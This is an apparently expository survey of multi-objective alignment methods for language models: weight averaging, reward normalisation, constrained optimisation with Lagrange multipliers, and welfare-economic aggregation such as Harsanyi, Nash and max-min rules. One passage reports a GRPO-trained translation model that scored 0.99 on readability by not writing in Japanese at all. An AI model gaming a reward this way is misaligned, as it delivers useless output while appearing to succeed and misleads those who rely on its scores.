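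Shi and colleagues describe a more drastic failure of parameter averaging. The attention layers of a language model multiply two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original with the reversed copy sets both matrices to zero. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ in this way. If they differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to combining their token probabilities as multi-objective decoding does.

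Experimental results for soups are mixed. On news summaries, Rame and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B soups were almost as good as models retrained for each weighting, and on Reddit posts they were marginally better. Shi and colleagues found that multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than soups when balancing three objectives equally. Jiang and colleagues got poor soups from a model with half a billion parameters, and suggest that its small size and short training may be the cause. A soup takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a developer has to measure its rewards before trusting the weights.

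### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps in the outcome

The steps along the frontier become more uneven as the penalty shrinks, as the value vectors in the three-reply example show.

| Weights | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.49, 0.49) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.55, 0.42) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.68, 0.29) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (1, 0) | (0.78, 0.19) | (1.00, 0.00) |

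With the smaller penalty, nearly all the change in the policy happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who trained eleven models at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get five near each end and one in the middle.

Jiang and colleagues derive the speed at which the outcome moves as the first weight, w, increases. For a single prompt with two rewards, it is

(1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r_1 − r_2),

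where the variance is over the replies of the optimal policy at that weight, and both objectives include the KL penalty. The variance is large when the policy divides its probability between replies that favour different objectives, and close to zero once it has settled on one reply. In the example with β = 0.05, the speed is about 12 at equal weights and 0.015 at (0.8, 0.2).

SURF corrects for this using the frontier's arc length, the distance along it. If we knew what fraction of the total length came before the point each weight produces, we could choose the weights at which that fraction is 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. We don't know this for a language model, so SURF estimates it. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly at each, and adds up the straight-line distances between neighbouring results. It then moves the weights part of the way towards values that would space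 the results equally, resumes training from the existing models, and repeats.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated lengths shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor proportional to 1/N². The proof covers two objectives and requires a change of variables that makes both strongly convex, so that each weighted sum has one optimum. The same constraints must bind at every weight, and the two rewards must differ enough that the speed never reaches zero. KL-penalised tasks with finitely many states and actions generally meet these conditions when policies are described by their occupancy measures, which also made the achievable set convex. The theorem also assumes that each training run reliably gets closer to its optimum, which nobody has shown for PPO on a language model.

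On Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test with a trade-off between treasure value and travel time, SURF reduced the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 17 to 1.45. On a two-objective version of the mountain car problem, the average ratio fell from 75 to 3.75, though both figures varied greatly between runs. On the Reddit summaries, the area under the measured frontier was 7% larger with SURF than with evenly spaced weights, a difference of less than one standard deviation, so the more even coverage did not visibly reduce quality.

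However, equal distances are not necessarily equally important. Arc length depends on the units of the rewards, so doubling every helpfulness score would change which points are evenly spaced under SURF.

### Rescaling a reward changes the weights

Units also affect the policy itself. Multiplying r_1 by a constant c has the same effect on the formula as multiplying w_1 by c. If we then divide the weights by their sum S so that they add up to one, we must also divide β by S to keep the same policy. Doubling the helpfulness scores in the example therefore shifts equal weights to two thirds and one third and reduces β from 0.5 to 0.33. On the original scale, the value vector moves from (0.48, 0.48) to (0.65, 0.32).

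*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that attempts to remove a bias from a reward model may also change the reward's overall scale, and with it the effective β. A change in how hard training optimises can then look like a change in what it optimises for.

Some training algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rescale rewards automatically. GRPO samples several replies to each prompt, adds up each reply's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the rewards' overall scale but leaves their relative scales unchanged. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the larger spread then dominates the training signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are about 0.2 and 0.98.

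Ichihara and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. In one example, the model trained with GRPO scored 0.99 out of 1 on readability by not writing in Japanese at all. A separate language model used as a judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When they divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding the two, that figure rose to 69%.

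*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation for image generators, to stop what it calls "loud" rewards from overriding the chosen weights. Normalisation makes the weights easier to interpret, but their meaning still varies because the standard deviation is calculated from the replies to one prompt at one stage of training. If all the replies to a prompt are almost equally safe, a trivial difference in safety counts as much as a serious difference does on another prompt. The trained policy may therefore not match the closed form for any single set of weights.

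*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but reports that weights often fail to set the intended priority when one objective is much easier than the other. The model tends to maximise the easy reward whatever its weight. The closed form suggests a possible reason: good replies on the harder objective are rare under the reference policy, and a reply that this policy gives once in a thousand times needs about 6.9β more weighted reward than a common reply to become equally probable. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold, but the resulting objective is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards.

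### The cost of committing to one weighting

Even carefully chosen weights may not match the compromise that users want. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares a model trained for one weighting with a system that picks the best available reply once the weights are known. If the training weights and the new weights have different best replies and β is small enough, the trained model does worse than that system under the new weights. Gans calls the difference a "capability tax".

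Suppose we train with weights (0.8, 0.2) and then judge the result with weights (0.2, 0.8). With a tiny β, the model always gives reply A, which scores 0.2 under the new weights, while B scores 0.8, so the regret is 0.6. If the new weights are (0.6, 0.4) instead, A is still the best reply, and the regret goes to zero as β does. This happens only when the best reply under the training weights is also the best under the new ones.

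The best single reply is a demanding benchmark because even a policy trained for the right weights falls short of it as long as the penalty keeps some probability on other replies. It is fairer to compare against a model retrained for the new weights at the same β. With β = 0.5, the model trained for (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.37 under the new weights (0.2, 0.8), while the retrained model scores 0.60. The untrained reference policy scores 0.48, so training for the wrong weights was worse than not training.

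Gans proposes instead to keep a broadly capable model, generate several replies and select among them once the weights are known. In the example, ten replies from the reference policy include at least one B 98% of the time. After training for (0.8, 0.2) with β = 0.05, B appears about once in 160,000 replies, so selection can no longer recover it. Generating many replies takes time and computing power, and Gans accepts that training for one weighting can be the better choice when a system doesn't have enough of them. In that case Gans recommends a larger penalty, which keeps more of the alternatives likely enough to be generated.

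## Is a limit on harm different from a weight on harm?

A developer who doesn't want to choose weights can set a limit instead: decide how harmless the model must be on average, then make it as helpful as possible. This gives the constrained problem

maximise J_1(π) subject to J_2(π) ≥ τ,

where J_1 is helpfulness, J_2 is harmlessness and τ is the limit. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF trains a chat model in roughly this way, by keeping the average of a learned safety cost below a threshold. Setting a limit seems quite unlike setting a weight, but the usual way to solve the constrained problem is to search for a weight.

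### From a limit to an exchange rate

The search uses a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harmlessness. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_1(π) + λ(J_2(π) − τ).

A policy loses λ points for every point by which it misses the limit, and gains at the same rate for exceeding it. If λ is fixed, the term λτ is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian means maximising J_1 + λJ_2. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into an ordinary weighted sum with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). A multiplier of 1 gives equal weights, and a multiplier of 4 gives 0.2 and 0.8.

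Let d(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. For a policy that meets the limit, the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's helpfulness, so every d(λ) is an upper bound on the best helpfulness the limit permits. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest d(λ) and that best helpfulness. Strong duality means that the gap is zero. It holds if the achievable value vectors form a convex set, as they do when policies can randomise, and if some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

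*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for multi-step tasks and concludes that limits and weights trace the same frontier. It also shows that the result holds approximately for sufficiently rich parametrised policies, which is encouraging for large networks, but states that this doesn't make the problem solvable in every case. A duality gap can reappear if nobody knows exactly how the world responds to actions and the policy has to meet its limit under the worst possibility. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which closes when only one possibility remains.

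Strong duality also tells us what the multiplier means. Let p(τ) be the best helpfulness available under the limit τ, and λ* the multiplier that minimises d. Every policy then satisfies J_1 + λ*(J_2 − τ) ≤ p(τ). A policy that meets some other limit τ′ has J_2 ≥ τ′, so

p(τ′) ≤ p(τ) − λ*(τ′ − τ).

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches the frontier at τ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope is −λ*, so the multiplier is the helpfulness we give up for one more point of harmlessness. If the most helpful policy already meets the limit, the limit doesn't bind and the multiplier can be zero. On a convex frontier, every binding limit therefore corresponds to some weight.

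In the earlier example with two prompts, one of them more innocent, the rate changes along the frontier. The corners were (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0.3). At a limit of 0.9, one more point of harmlessness reduces helpfulness by 2.5 points, and at a limit of 0.5 it reduces helpfulness by 1 point. At exactly 0.8, any multiplier from 1 to 2.5 works. These multipliers correspond to helpfulness weights between 0.29 and 0.5, the same range that selected the corner (0.5, 0.8) before.

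### A limit of 0.3 with three replies

In the three-reply example, the best policies are mixes of A (the full answer) and B (the refusal), and their two values add up to 1. With τ = 0.3, the most helpful permitted policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and scores (0.7, 0.3). The Lagrangian of each reply is

- A: 1 − 0.3λ
- B: 0.7λ
- C: 0.45 + 0.15λ

A has the largest value when λ is below 1, and B does when λ is above 1. The maximum of the three values is smallest at λ = 1, where A and B both have 0.7 and C has 0.6. That minimum of 0.7 equals the helpfulness of the best permitted policy, so there is no duality gap.

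But a multiplier of 1 means equal weights, and with equal weights every mix of A and B gets the same score. The matching weight therefore doesn't single out (0.7, 0.3), as the limit does.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, which it must pass through to get from one region to the other. Choosing at random between its two moves at every step solves the problem. Suppose the robot instead maximizes the total reward it earns from its visits. If visits to the two regions earn less than visits to the place between them, the robot returns to that place every second step and cannot spend a third of its time in each region. If they earn more, it never leaves the region it is in. If all three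 earn the same, every policy earns the same total reward.

The difference is larger for deterministic policies. Because A breaks the limit of 0.3 and C is more helpful than B, the limit selects C, the partial answer that no weights can select. The duality gap is then 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. A limit can therefore select policies in the dents of a frontier, although the multiplier method can't find them.

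A KL penalty removes the tie, but the multiplier must still be set very accurately if β is small. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives the three replies equal probability, a multiplier of about 0.955 gives a harmlessness of 0.30, while 0.90 gives 0.13 and 1.00 gives 0.50. A developer who cares about the level of harmlessness can much more easily specify that level and let an algorithm find the multiplier.

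### Why a learner can keep swinging

A primal-dual learner adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn. It improves the policy for the current λ, measures the policy's harmlessness, and raises λ if the result is below the limit or lowers it if the result is above:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(J_2(π) − τ)),

where η is the step size. Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the learner finds the best reply for each λ. While λ is below 1, it gives A, misses the limit by 0.3 and raises λ by 0.03. Once λ is above 1, it gives B, exceeds the limit by 0.7 and lowers λ by 0.07. It settles into a cycle of ten rounds, seven with A and three with B. The average over the cycle is exactly (0.7, 0.3), but the policy in any one round is always A or always B.

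This is average-iterate convergence, which means that the average over all rounds approaches the solution. Last-iterate convergence is stronger and means that the most recent policy does too. Developers normally deploy the most recent policy. They could deploy the average instead by saving many versions and picking one at random for each request, but this takes a lot of storage. Averaging the versions' parameters isn't guaranteed to give a policy near the solution.

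Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the rewards collected along the way meet every limit in the long run, and that the main objective's average falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible distance between a reward and its limit. In our example B is 0.7, so the loss is at most 0.025. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and a policy that is optimal for each multiplier. They propose training one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and still updating the multiplier after deployment. This may suit a patrolling robot, but in a chat assistant a run of refusals would lower the multiplier, and the next user might get the full answer for reasons unrelated to the request.

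Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, try to make the last policy converge. They illustrate the difficulty with problems like a game in which one player chooses x to raise the product xy and another chooses y to lower it. The solution is (0, 0), but if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the point (x, y) spirals outwards, and its distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 rounds.

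Their optimistic method first makes a trial update of both the policy and the multiplier. It then uses the trial multiplier to make the real update of the policy, and the trial policy's harmlessness to make the real update of the multiplier. Looking one step ahead in this way damps the rotation. With a KL penalty, Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference policy that gives every reply at least some probability p_min, they prove that

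KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ constant · ρ^(t−1)

for some ρ below 1, where π* and λ* are the solution and t counts the rounds. This is called a linear rate, although the error shrinks geometrically. If ρ were 0.99, the bound would halve about every 69 rounds.

That theorem applies to a policy whose probabilities the method can set freely. For a neural network, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that the last policy is near the solution. The additional error is a per-round term multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), or 200 if ρ is 0.99. The per-round term depends on the accuracy of the updates and on p_min, which is tiny when a reply has hundreds of tokens, so the bound on the distance from the solution may well be too loose to be useful.

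Li, Ju and Shroff also tested the method on two problems. The first has two replies scored like A and B, a harmlessness limit of 0.7, β = 0.05 and a reference policy that is already optimal. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones converged. The second test used a 7-billion-parameter model. The optimistic version met the safety limit and ended with better helpfulness and safety scores than the ordinary one. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable, so we don't know how much the method helps when the steps are well tuned. The optimistic version used with this model also looked ahead only when updating the multiplier, and used PPO for the policy.

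### Letting users set targets

The algorithm can also work out several multipliers at once. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, let users set a target c_i for every objective and look for the policy closest to the reference that meets them all:

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to J_i(π) ≥ c_i for every i.

The solution has the same closed form as before, except that multipliers λ replace the weights divided by β. We find the multipliers by maximising λ·c − log Z(λ), where Z(λ) is the average of exp(λ·r) over replies from the reference model. This function is concave and evaluating it requires no new training, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from 2,000 sampled replies. If the search does not converge, they conclude that the targets are unachievable. In the three-reply example, targets of (0.6, 0.3) are achievable, but (0.6, 0.5) would make the multipliers grow without limit because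 no policy's values add up to more than 1.

Each multiplier is now the extra divergence from the reference model needed to raise an objective by one more point. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, Wang and colleagues set targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness at the 50th, then the 60th, then the 70th percentile of the original model's scores, and required three measures of text quality to stay the same. The multiplier for humour rose from 2.5 to 6.3 and then to 12.8. At the 80th percentile, the targets could not be met. A user would struggle to guess these multipliers but could easily understand a target such as "as funny as the top 30% of current replies".

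However, the trained models often missed their targets. At the 70th percentile, fine-tuning lowered helpfulness from −1.47 to −2.28 and the coherence score from 0.43 to 0.10. Choosing among several replies from the original model raised them to −1.29 and 0.45. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues drew random targets above the original levels of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both objectives improved in only 55% of results with reply selection and 52% with fine-tuning. With random weights, the figures were 21% and 35%, but nobody had chosen those weights to improve both. The multipliers are correct for the ideal policy, but a developer still has to measure whether the trained model comes close to it.

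*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) applies limits directly to human comparisons, without first fitting a reward to each reply. Its method, constrained MOPO, is unrelated to Xiong and Singh's method of the same acronym. Constrained MOPO maximises the policy's win rate on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring a minimum win rate on each of the others. Win rates estimated from limited data may be too high, so the method applies each limit to a deliberately low estimate. The dual again gives the multipliers, and a formula then determines how much more or less probable each reply should become.

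In practice, the algorithm sets the limits instead of the user. It periodically resets each limit to a fraction of an earlier policy's win rate, and also replaces the reference policy. With a fraction of 0.9, five resets could in principle let a win rate fall by 41%. The limits therefore guide training but don't guarantee any particular level of safety.

Agnihotri and colleagues used constrained MOPO to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and report normalised scores of 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. The strongest competing method, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt, scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20. Constrained MOPO was much better on helpfulness and humour but slightly worse on harmlessness, so it did not dominate the other method in this test. Agnihotri and colleagues leave a rigorous theory of constrained MOPO to future work.

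### Keeping to the limit while learning

Any of these methods may break the limit during training. This hardly matters if only a reward model sees the output, but it does if the learner is driving a car or answering real users. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can, with high probability, stay within its limits in every round, even though it starts without knowing the rewards, the harms or how its actions affect the world.

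The learner must know one strictly safe policy and its cost. In each episode, it computes a candidate policy from optimistic estimates of the rewards, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. If this estimate exceeds the limit, the learner runs the safe policy with just enough probability to bring the average down to the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe policy costs 0.1 and the candidate might cost 0.5. The learner then runs each policy with probability 0.5, and the expected cost is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.3. This counts as zero violation, although half of these episodes may run a policy that exceeds the limit on its own.

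Li, Shu and colleagues measure compromises between objectives with a smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization instead of a weighted sum. After T episodes, the returned policy falls short of the best safe compromise by an amount of order 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. The bound's largest term also grows with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy until it has estimated the cost well enough, still without violations. If it knows no safe policy, the total violation stays below a constant that doesn't grow with T.

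A chat developer has an obvious safe policy, which is to refuse everything. But the theorem also requires a finite list of states, and its bound grows with the number of states to the power 3/2. If every possible beginning of a conversation is a state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces about 10^47 states after ten tokens. The result is therefore a guarantee for small, well-defined tasks. Li, Shu and colleagues report no experiments, and it is not yet known whether a similar guarantee is possible for a language model.

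### What limits and weights assume about people's values

With fixed weights, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any loss of harmlessness, always at the same exchange rate. Under a limit, no gain in helpfulness makes up for harmlessness below τ, and harmlessness above τ adds no value. A developer who maximises helpfulness under a limit of 0.3 would have to choose (0.70, 0.30) even if a better model could score (0.69, 0.90). Few people hold either view consistently. The constrained problem that Li, Ju and Shroff study maximises a weighted sum of some objectives subject to limits on others, so it can combine the two views by including harmlessness in both the sum and the limits.

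Written rules for AI models often have this mixed form. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. However, models have to interpret the Model Spec as a text, and a boundary in it is not a constraint on an average reward.

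A boundary of that kind also applies to each action, whereas J_2(π) ≥ τ applies only to the average. The policy that scores (0.7, 0.3) meets its limit while giving the full answer to 70% of the people who ask. With several prompts, a model can offset a dangerous answer to one with harmless answers to the rest. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) distinguishes limits on the average from three stricter kinds, which restrict how often the cost is too high, the average cost in the worst cases, or the cost in every case. These limits give very different policies for the three replies.

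| Requirement on harmlessness | Most helpful policy | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.3 | 70% A, 30% B | (0.70, 0.30) |
| At most 10% of replies below 0.3 | 10% A, 90% C | (0.505, 0.405) |
| Worst 10% of replies average at least 0.3 | 3.3% A, 96.7% C | (0.468, 0.435) |
| Every reply at least 0.3 | 100% C | (0.45, 0.45) |

Under the strictest requirement, the policy gives the partial answer every time, even though it is allowed to randomise. Average helpfulness is 0.25 points lower than in the first row, which may be acceptable if a single full answer could help someone build a bomb.

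A limit on the harm of every reply is harder to enforce than a limit on average harm, because a language model normally gives every possible reply some probability, however small. Training can make a forbidden reply very rare, but excluding it takes a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. The filter needs a correct score for every reply, whereas a limit on average harm can tolerate scoring errors that cancel out.

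## When is a weighted sum the wrong compromise?

The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from welfare economics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who evaluates prospects on behalf of several people and accepts a few plausible conditions must rank those prospects by a weighted sum of the people's utilities. In alignment, groups of users or objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness can take the place of the people. Anyone who wants a different compromise has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions or dispute the numbers that go into the sum.

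### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking follows expected utility too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This condition is called ex-ante Pareto.

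Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem by dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob. Give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Let U(a, b) be the overall utility when Ann gets something worth a to her and Bob gets something worth b to him, and set U(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin flips. One gives a to Ann and b to Bob on heads, and the worst outcome to both on tails. The other gives a to Ann and the worst outcome to Bob on heads, and b to Bob and the worst outcome to Ann on tails. Each person has the same chances either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the two coin flips are equally good overall. Expected utility then gives

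½U(a, b) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b).

Ann is indifferent between a utility of *a* for certain and her best outcome with probability *a*, so U(a, 0) = a · U(1, 0). The same goes for Bob, so the overall utility is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, with weights U(1, 0) and U(0, 1).

We can't use the theorem to choose the weights. The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Without that assumption the theorem still holds, but more than one set of weights may produce the same ranking. If A and B were the only replies in the three-reply example, helpfulness and harmlessness would always add up to 1, so any weights that favour helpfulness would give the same ranking.

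The conclusion also doesn't depend on meeting the Pareto conditions exactly. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the overall judgment violates them by at most some fixed amount, some weighted sum differs from that judgment by at most half that amount.

An average reward follows expected utility by construction, so the theorem applies to the three replies. Someone who prefers C, the partial answer, to a coin flip between A and B rejects ex-ante Pareto, because the coin flip has the higher average on both objectives. Someone who thinks a 70/30 mix of A and B is better than either reply alone rejects expected utility, under which a mix is never better than the better of the two replies. The axiom they reject is independence, which requires that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order. A weighted sum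 cannot single out the 70/30 mix, but this doesn't matter to someone who accepts all three premises, because they have no reason to care which reply the model gives when A and B tie.

### Indifference to how evenly value is spread

With equal weights, a weighted sum treats giving two people 5 units each as just as good as giving one of them 10 and the other nothing. Many people find this hard to accept. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's results as pathbreaking, and that Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics.

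Sen's objection concerns what the utilities measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that utilities describe how good gambles are for a person and need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, the even split has a total utility of 4.47 and the uneven one 3.16. The theorem therefore lets us give priority to the worse off, but it ties that priority to caution about risk, since the same square root makes a certain 5 better for one person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities. He argued that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections, though several questions of interpretation remain.

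For a reward model, the objection is that the scores may be on the wrong scale to count as utilities in Harsanyi's sense. Suppose the correct utility is the square root of each score. A and B keep their values, but C moves from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.67, 0.67), well above the line from A to B. Any weight on helpfulness between 0.33 and 0.67 now selects C. A defender of weighted sums can thus say that the problem lay in the scores rather than the sum. This defense is good in principle, but in practice a developer would have to find the right transformation, which comparisons between single replies do not reveal.

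### Parties that expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when several parties share a machine and hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

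If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot follow it, because the colour doesn't affect what either of them gets from a slice. With a weight on Alice between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range one of them gets the whole cake whatever its colour. At the two boundary weights, ties leave the robot some freedom, but Critch and Russell find that one party still expects at most 20.

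The robot can fix this by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, so giving her the whole cake has the largest weighted sum. Critch and Russell prove that, when parties disagree about the world, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows such a rule for some initial weights, with the usual exception for weights of zero. If the parties share the same beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

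Despite this result, the Pareto optimal policies still maximise a fixed weighted sum if we calculate it before any observation and use each party's own beliefs for that party's utility. But applying the same weights again after the robot has learned something fails.

We can also question whether Pareto optimality is worth having here. Alice and Bob together expect 54, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The policy they both prefer always yields a total of 30, which is 10 less than splitting the cake. The shifts in weight can also become extreme. If ten independent cakes with the same odds all turned out red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's would reach about 3.5 billion to 1, and Bob would have practically no say in what the robot did afterwards. Critch and Russell note that the parties must remain willing to honour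 the agreement after its implicit bets have been settled.

Preference data may well hide disagreements about facts. Two annotators who care equally about safety may score the same answer about pyrotechnics differently because one of them thinks most people who ask are technicians. A reward model trained on their scores doesn't separate what they value from what they believe.

### Protecting the worst-off group

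Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the sum with the value of the worst-off group. If J_u(π) is the average reward that group u gives the policy, their objective is

maximise min_u J_u(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Without the KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the minimum value may be only weakly Pareto optimal. Values of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) have the same minimum, so a learner might choose the first. A KL penalty makes the optimum unique, which rules out such ties once we subtract the penalty from every group's value. The user also has no weights to adjust. In the three-reply example, with objectives in place of groups and no penalty, the max-min rule always selects (0.5, 0.5).

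Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by training several reward models. They assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' data, and repeat. They then train the policy in rounds. In each round, they identify the group with the lowest value and take a training step on that group's reward.

The paper also proves a lower bound on what a group loses when developers pool all the comparisons into one reward. The bound increases as the group becomes smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it measures the loss against a model trained for that group alone. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy, including the max-min policy, can match both.

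The main experiment used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators and started from the language model Tulu2-7B. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. On one dataset, the policy trained on that reward beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy scored 57.5% and 60%. But its training data came from equal numbers of users in each group, so we should compare it with a single reward trained on an equal mix, which scored 56% and 52%. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiment also didn't compare the max-min rule with a simple average of separate reward models. It is therefore better evidence for keeping the groups' rewards separate than for the max-min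 rule.

### Nash welfare and power means

Nash welfare is a compromise between the total and the minimum. It multiplies the values instead of adding them:

(J_1(π) · J_2(π) · … · J_M(π))^(1/M).

A gain of 0.1 raises the product more if it goes to an objective at 0.2 than to one at 0.8, but every gain counts. The weighted sum, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule all belong to one family, the weighted power mean

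(w_1 J_1^p + w_2 J_2^p + …)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The weighted power mean with exponent p equals the weighted sum at p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the weighted Nash product J_1^w_1 · J_2^w_2 · …, and as p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum, whatever the weights. A smaller p puts more emphasis on the lowest values. As long as all values and weights are positive and p is finite, the power mean rises whenever any value rises, so the policies that maximize it are Pareto optimal. Users can adjust the result through both the weights and p. Xiong and Singh use power means to define acceptable outcomes in their projection MOPO method, and they reach those outcomes by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

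The weighted Nash product requires positive values, which is awkward for learned rewards because the Bradley-Terry model leaves their zero point arbitrary. In the three-reply example, the product with weights (0.7, 0.3) selects the mix (0.7, 0.3). Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes none of the predicted comparisons, but the product now selects A every time. This happens because the lowest harmlessness value is now 1 instead of 0, so refusing increases the product by a smaller proportion.

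*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for learning a Nash compromise from several parties' comparisons. Its motivating example has three options, X, Y and Z. Half the population gives them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half 0, ½ and 1. If we pool the comparisons, each pair of options splits the population evenly, so no reward model can be used to identify Y as the compromise. If we keep the parties' labels and learn two rewards, Nash welfare selects Y, which gives both parties ½.

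Their method assumes that each party's reward is a linear function of d known features, and that only r combinations of these features matter, the same r for all M parties. It estimates all the rewards together and works out how wrong each estimate could plausibly be. It then scores every candidate policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards and picks the best. This pessimism prevents the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it. With n comparisons per party, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times

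C* · √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

The factor C* is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of replies that the best policy would give. The middle term shrinks as the number of parties grows, because comparisons from all of them are used to learn which features matter. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order C*√(r/n) in the worst case. The chosen policy is also approximately Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative can raise one party's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another's.

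The same bound holds for the plain average and for the worst-off party, so choosing between these rules is a question of values and doesn't make the rewards harder to learn. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's rewards separately. Pooling all the parties left a substantial gap even with plenty of data.

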